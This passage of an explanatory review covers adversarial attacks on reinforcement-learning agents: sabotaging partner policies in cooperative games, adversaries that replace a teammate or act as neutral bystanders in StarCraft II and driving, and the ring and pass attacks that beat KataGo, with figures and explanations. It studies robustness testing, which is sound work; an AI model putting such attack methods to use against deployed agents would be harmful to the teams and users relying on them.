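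Lauffer and colleagues conclude from the score of 240 that the cramped room allows very little real diversity. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that a counterclockwise partner reduces the self-play agent's score to 4.6 in the same kitchen. The policies in the diverse set spent part of their training cooperating with each other, which may have taught them to move in either direction. The score of 240 is better evidence that this training produces adaptable agents than that the kitchen has only one convention.

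*Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) also found sabotage in CoMeDi's policies, in a simple movement game where an agent can end play by leaving the area. The paper's own method, which simulates many more continuations of each game, produced less sabotage.

A further loophole concerns situations that arise only with the target. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, generate partners that maximise the gap between the best possible partner's score and the target's. To keep these partners competent, they add a reward for the score with the best possible partner, weighted by λ. This guarantees that score to be at least

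λ/(λ + 1) · R_max + 1/(λ + 1) · R_min

where R_max is the best score any team can get and R_min is the lowest score that any partner can force on the target. If these are 240 and 0, λ = 1 guarantees at least 120. But a partner can meet this standard and still sabotage the target in states that it never reaches with its ideal partner. Their solution is to apply the competence reward from every state visited in training, including those reached with the target.

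The best-response condition has the same gap in theory, because it depends only on the adversary's total result with one partner, so it doesn't constrain the adversary in states the two never reach. The small share of training spent cooperating with the target should narrow the gap in practice.

### An attacker on the team

A tester worried about a hijacked robot or a malicious participant has no reason to exclude sabotage. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) replace one member of a trained team with an adversary and keep the others' policies fixed. The adversary can't see its teammates' networks or rewards, or alter what they observe. It trains with access to the full game state but afterwards acts only on its own observations.

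Li, Guo and colleagues train an adversary to make its teammates fail together, which takes more than playing badly itself. A helper agent learns by trial and error which action by each teammate would do the most damage to the team, and the adversary is rewarded for pushing teammates towards those actions. The adversary's reward also measures how much its actions affect theirs. Mutual information, a standard measure of this kind, can also rise when the adversary adapts to its teammates, so the researchers keep only the part that reflects the adversary's influence on them. They report successful attacks in StarCraft II, on simulated robots and on a swarm of real robots.

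Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a team that loses a member may fail for that reason alone, without anyone misleading the rest. They report, without giving figures, that making just one team member act at random could severely increase the failure rate in their experiments. A test that replaces a team member with an adversary therefore needs a comparison with a member who acts randomly or does nothing, and only damage beyond what that member causes is evidence that the adversary misled the team.

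### An attacker on the sidelines

Peng and colleagues avoid this problem by using neutral agents, which belong to neither side. In StarCraft II, these are extra units that do not attack the target's army, and in a driving simulator they are other cars. The StarCraft II targets had trained with neutral units that moved at random, so bystanders were not new to them.

The attacker doesn't know the target's reward, so Peng and colleagues reward the neutral agents for damage to the target and for delay, both of which lead to failure. The neutral agents also see only part of the game, so a network with memory estimates the reward for each step from what they see. It learns by comparing the sum of its estimates with the outcome of the game.

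| Task | Target's success rate, no attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One marine against one | 100% | 4% |
| One large unit against 30 small ones | 100% | 10% |
| Eight marines against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Mixed army of ten against ten | 96% | 0% |
| Motorway driving | 100% | 12% |
| Crossing a junction | 72% | 28% |

These rates don't show whether the targets were at fault, because a bystander might make success impossible for anyone. On a map with six units against eight, a target that won no games under attack won 80% after it trained against the same neutral agents. Winning was therefore possible, and the original target had played badly. But retraining also lowered the target's success rate without an attack from 95% to 35%, a much larger loss than in KataGo's case, where repairs reduced ordinary strength only slightly.

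A stronger defence, developed for two-player zero-sum games, kept the success rate in the one-marine task at 82% under attack. The success rate fell to 38% when Peng and colleagues retrained the adversaries with a different number of neutral units.

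## Why opponents that beat superhuman agents often play badly

The ring adversary beats KataGo, which beats professional Go players, but the adversary loses to amateurs. One of them was Tony Wang, a Go novice who helped build it. *Human games* notes that this test was flawed because the adversary searched as if Wang were KataGo playing without search, so it kept expecting replies that he didn't make. But it also lost to other novices when Wang and colleagues put it on the Go server KGS for a month.

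Results like these are non-transitive, so a single rating per player cannot describe them. The Elo system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, so a player who wins 97% of games should be rated 400 · log₁₀(0.97/0.03) ≈ 604 points above the opponent. The adversary would be by far the strongest player in the world if it were rated only on its games against KataGo, but would rank below a novice if it were rated only on its games against Wang.

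### A best response can lose to almost everyone else

Suppose a target plays rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. The table shows the average result of always making the same move, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

| | Against the target | Against always-paper | Against always-scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Always paper** | 0.10 | 0 | −1 |
| **Always scissors** | −0.10 | 1 | 0 |

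Always-paper is the best response to the target, winning 40% of games and losing 30%. Always-scissors loses an average of 0.10 per game to the target but beats always-paper every time. The same cycle occurs in Go, where the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the novice, and the novice beats the adversary.

In Go, the adversary's reward depends only on positions that come up against KataGo, so nothing corrects its mistakes in other positions. It learns to set traps that KataGo falls into, even if most people would see them. An amateur who captures the small group inside the ring escapes the trap and takes the game into positions that were rare in the adversary's training.

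Wang and colleagues expect that self-play has already exposed the easy exploits and taught the agent to answer them. Agents practise good plans most in self-play, so the remaining exploits tend to involve moves that good players would reject. People had used KataGo as a sparring partner and analysis tool since 2019, but as far as the team knows, nobody had found the pass attack or the ring attack.

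Playing oddly is not enough, though. None of the team's simple hand-written attacks worked well against the patched KataGo. One of them, Edge, won almost half its games as White against the unpatched version, presumably by getting KataGo to pass too early, since the patch only restricts passing.

### Do strong players stop beating one another in circles?

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel et al., 2020) argues that the strategies in a game form a shape like a spinning top. Height represents strength, and width represents non-transitivity, meaning how many strategies at that strength beat one another in cycles. The top is widest in the middle, where many styles counter one another, and narrow at both ends, because there are few ways to play nearly perfectly and few ways to lose to everyone.

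A proof that long games contain long cycles uses strategies that signal to each other. Each strategy has a number and reveals it through its early moves, while either side can still win. A fixed rule then decides which of the two numbers should lose, and the strategy with that number loses on purpose. If the opening has room for n yes-or-no signals, a cycle can include 2ⁿ strategies, or 1,024 with ten signals.

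There is also evidence from human players. *JiangJun* (2023), a study of Xiangqi (Chinese chess), sorted players by rating and measured how many of them counter one another at each level. The number was largest at middle ratings and fell towards the lowest and highest ratings.

Wang and colleagues take the spinning-top hypothesis to imply that results involving a program as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive, and they present their adversary as evidence against the hypothesis. The conflict is clearest if the hypothesis means that every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. If KataGo were in a higher layer than the novice, the adversary would be too, because it beats KataGo and so cannot be in a lower layer than KataGo. The adversary would then have to beat the novice, but it loses to the novice, so KataGo and the novice would have to share a layer.

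That clearly misdescribes their ordinary strength. Either real games do not divide into such strict layers, or KataGo is much further from perfect play than its record against people suggests, and probably both are true. The hypothesis could still hold at the top, because a perfect player has no weaknesses to exploit.

The evidence for the hypothesis also has little bearing on trained adversaries. For Go, Czarnecki and colleagues sampled strategies on a 3 by 3 board. The Xiangqi data include only players trying to beat whoever they met, and none who had trained to beat one particular opponent. This difference mattered a lot in AlphaStar's league, where the main agents formed about 200 cycles among themselves and the exploiters took part in millions. Czarnecki and colleagues themselves warn that reinforcement learning can find very weak strategies that still beat a given opponent.

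On the NeurIPS page for *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), one reviewer doubted that the spinning-top shape reveals much about skill. If a coin toss decided every result among 1,000 strategies, each would beat about 500 others, give or take 16. Most would end up in the middle and very few at the ends, much as in the spinning top. The reviewer wanted to see the analysis repeated on randomly generated games.

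In answer to the same reviewer's question, a best response is not always a real improvement in games like Go, where nothing is hidden, even if the target has some chance of playing every possible move. A trap that works against the target 95% of the time is still worth setting, but it loses to a player who always avoids it.

### Why KataGo misjudges rings

In comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, David Wu estimates that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and makes the Go news. His estimate is informal, but KataGo's training supports it. When a few tenths of a percent of self-play games began from ring positions, the network's predictions for many such positions changed dramatically within two months, so rings must have been much rarer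 in the earlier training data.

Wu suspects that, with so few examples, the network learned a shortcut for counting a group's liberties, the empty points next to it. The correct method counts each of these points once. In the shortcut, each stone adds its own liberties to the total from the stone on one side and passes the sum to the stone on the other. This works for a line of stones, or one with branches, because each liberty reaches a given stone only once. In a ring, the total would return to its starting stone, and the network would add the same liberties again.

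If a ring has six liberties and the count goes around three times, the network would act as if the ring had 18. Playing elsewhere would then look safe, although the opponent needs only six moves to capture. The shortcut is simpler than a correct count because it doesn't track which stones have already been counted, and it gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of games. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because they are very common and a few layers of the network can take in the whole shape.

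The best evidence for Wu's account comes from his edited positions, in which breaking the ring removes the misjudgment even though the inner group stays surrounded. He also found that three other programs, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, badly misjudged rings. He was over 70% confident in the general idea that the network builds its judgment from local steps and had too little data to correct it. The later vision-transformer test suggests that the cause isn't specific to convolutional networks, but it doesn't rule out a counting shortcut, since a transformer could learn one too.

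Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside KataGo's network, which processes a position in layers that each produce many grids of numbers, called channels. They compared these numbers for two positions that differ by one stone, which completes the ring in one of them. The numbers were fairly similar at layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly at layer 26.

On the ring position, the activations of a later KataGo network that had trained on rings differed from the original network's in the same channels and in a similar pattern. Training on rings had therefore changed the network's response in much the same way as removing the ring from the board. This makes those channels a good place to look for the fault, but it does not show what they compute or that they cause the blunder. A stronger test would be to overwrite them with their values from the broken ring and check whether KataGo's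 estimate changes.

Self-play helps explain why KataGo did not correct the error by itself. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* suggests that playing an opponent of identical strength and reasoning discourages exploration and can leave training stuck. With rings, both sides make the same misjudgment. A player that evaluates a ring as safe has no reason to attack it, so few games end with the capture that would correct the misjudgment.

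Another commenter in the *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* discussion combined the two explanations. In their example, a network can't recognise rings in general and has learned to avoid them only in the top left corner. When an exploiter moves its rings to the top right, the network learns to avoid those but forgets the top left, and the cycle continues around the board forever. Over the nine rounds of attack and repair, KataGo did fail to recognise new kinds of ring, as in this example, but it didn't forget the old ones, which Tseng and colleagues attribute to a training window long enough to include games from every round.

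Developers have fixed other weaknesses that Go programs shared. A well-known one involved the ladder, a zigzag chase across the board that ends in capture if nothing blocks its path. KataGo's developer gave the network an extra input that marks stones an opponent can capture this way. Wang's team also mentions the Flying Dagger, a complicated opening sequence. Both patterns are much more specific than a large ring of any shape, so they were probably easier to fix.

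### What more search repairs

Search corrects a mistake when the consequences fall within the moves it examines, as in the pass and gift attacks. Lan and colleagues point out that a program with unlimited search could examine every possible continuation and always find the best move.

With rings, the network is wrong about most of the positions that the search examines. The search averages the network's estimates, so if the ring hasn't been captured in nearly all those positions and the network rates it as safe, examining more of them won't change the average much. Only lines that reach the capture correct the error.

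The number of positions a search must examine grows quickly with depth. A search that considered seven moves at every turn would need about 118,000 positions to cover every line six moves deep, and 5.8 million to cover every line eight moves deep. The final ring adversary set its traps roughly two moves further ahead than an earlier version did. In practice, search concentrates on promising moves and can look much deeper along them, but this helps KataGo little if its network gives low probability to the moves that matter.

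Wang and colleagues found that KataGo judged decisive positions more accurately when it searched with more visits. They conclude that search will make an agent more robust, but not fully robust.

The adversary gains much less from searching than KataGo does. Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, it did best with 128 to 600 visits, and using more didn't help and may have hurt. KataGo was examining about seven times as many positions per move as the adversary, and thousands of times as many in the ten-million-visit games, so the adversary wasn't winning by calculating further ahead. Deeper search may not help it because its search predicts KataGo's moves as if KataGo did not search, and that assumption becomes less accurate the further ahead it looks.

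### The dispute over scoring rules

People have disagreed about whether KataGo made a mistake at all when it lost to the pass attack. Lan and colleagues object that the adversary wins only under the Tromp-Taylor rules, the usual automatic scoring rules for computer Go, and would lose if people scored the game. Some Go players dismissed the attack for the same reason, according to *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023), a post on the community site MetaFilter.

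Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo's training varied the rules from game to game and gave the current rules to the network as an input. A slightly modified version of Tromp-Taylor was at least as common in training as any other rule set. Wu put its share at a few percent of the training data, or as much as 20% when including rule sets with only minor differences.

KataGo lost under rules that it should have known how to play, but its prediction of a huge win was probably about right for a game between humans. The pass attack is therefore poor evidence that KataGo misunderstands which groups are alive or dead.

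The ring attack does not depend on the scoring rules, because the adversary captures the ring by ordinary play before the game is scored. Pelrine played on KGS under the server's normal conditions for human players. The MetaFilter post describes a video in which the Go teacher Nick Sibicky uses the attack to beat one of the strongest programs.

### Are Go programs still superhuman?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* originally described Go as "unsolved". Commenters objected that a game is solved only when its result under perfect play is known, and nobody has solved Go in that sense. The title was later changed, but the argument about "superhuman" continued.

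One commenter thought the title was still misleading, because people were using a strategy found by a training run that took 7% to 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The author replied that chess players prepare with computers too, and that if a player learned from an engine how to refute one of Magnus Carlsen's favourite openings and then beat him with it, the win would still be the player's. The commenter answered that preparing by querying a simulation of Carlsen millions of times would be a borderline case. Another pointed out that if Carlsen kept playing such an opening, he would probably have an answer ready. A frozen program has no such answer, which weakens the comparison with Carlsen.

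Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo also lose to the attack used against KataGo. A commenter who had objected that only KataGo was affected withdrew the objection after Tony Wang explained this. The adversary loses to Wang, yet it wins 3.5% of its games against ELF, which is stronger than any human. Wang calculated that a person with that win rate against the world's top-ranked player would be rated about 3,245 and be among the top 250 in the world.

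The number of visits at which KataGo becomes superhuman depends on what "superhuman" means. Wang and colleagues estimate about 128 visits, but say this relies on ratings being transitive at high levels of play. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold at 64. Both figures are reasonable estimates for games against professionals who play normally, but they don't apply to an opponent who knows the ring attack.

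In *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (Scientific American, July 2024), Adam Gleave, who worked on both Go projects, said his team had begun to use the term "typically superhuman". Wu said strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Wu's description fits the evidence best because it distinguishes average from worst-case performance, which the word "superhuman" alone does not.

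*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* makes the worst-case claim more precise by defining three kinds of robustness. An agent is human-robust if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would avoid. It is training-compute robust if training an adversary to beat it takes a great deal of compute, and inference-compute robust if it can efficiently overcome its weaknesses by using more compute during play. KataGo is clearly not human-robust, however strong it is on average.

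### Does an adversary have to play badly?

Adversaries often play badly partly because of what researchers count as an attack. Wang and colleagues required theirs to beat KataGo but lose to players whom KataGo beats, so an opponent that was simply stronger than KataGo would not have qualified.

In principle, an opponent could beat KataGo without playing badly. White received 6.5 extra points in the experiments, so there were no draws, and one colour must win with perfect play. A perfect player with that colour would beat KataGo without making a bad move. Nobody can train such a player, but Pelrine beats KataGo with the ring attack and would also easily beat the adversary's novice opponents.

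The adversary plays ordinary Go badly partly because it started from random weights and nothing in its training required it to learn ordinary Go well. League exploiters start from much stronger policies. AlphaStar's started from an imitation network, and ROA-Star's sometimes started from the latest main agent. They could still lose some of their general skill, because they trained only to beat their targets.

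Starting from a strong network can make weaknesses harder to find, though. The adversary that started from KataGo's 2022 weights made no progress, and the one that started from an early KataGo network found only the seki exploit. Each result comes from a single run, but they fit the idea that a strong player's habits keep the search close to plans the target already handles.

MADRID avoids this by choosing the starting position itself. Most of its reference policies would lose a full match against TiZero, yet in about 90% of the levels a weaker policy did better by playing ordinary good football, such as passing to an unmarked teammate. These policies didn't have to lure TiZero into a bad position, because the search had already put it there. The ring adversary, by contrast, has to start from an empty board and get KataGo to build the ring, and much of its strange play serves that purpose.

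Wins by a strong adversary are harder to interpret. If a player who loses to novices beats KataGo, KataGo must have a specific flaw, but an exploiter that began as a copy of the main agent may beat it either by finding a flaw or by becoming a better player. To tell which, the tester has to check whether the target made mistakes in the lost games that a weaker policy would have avoided from the same positions.
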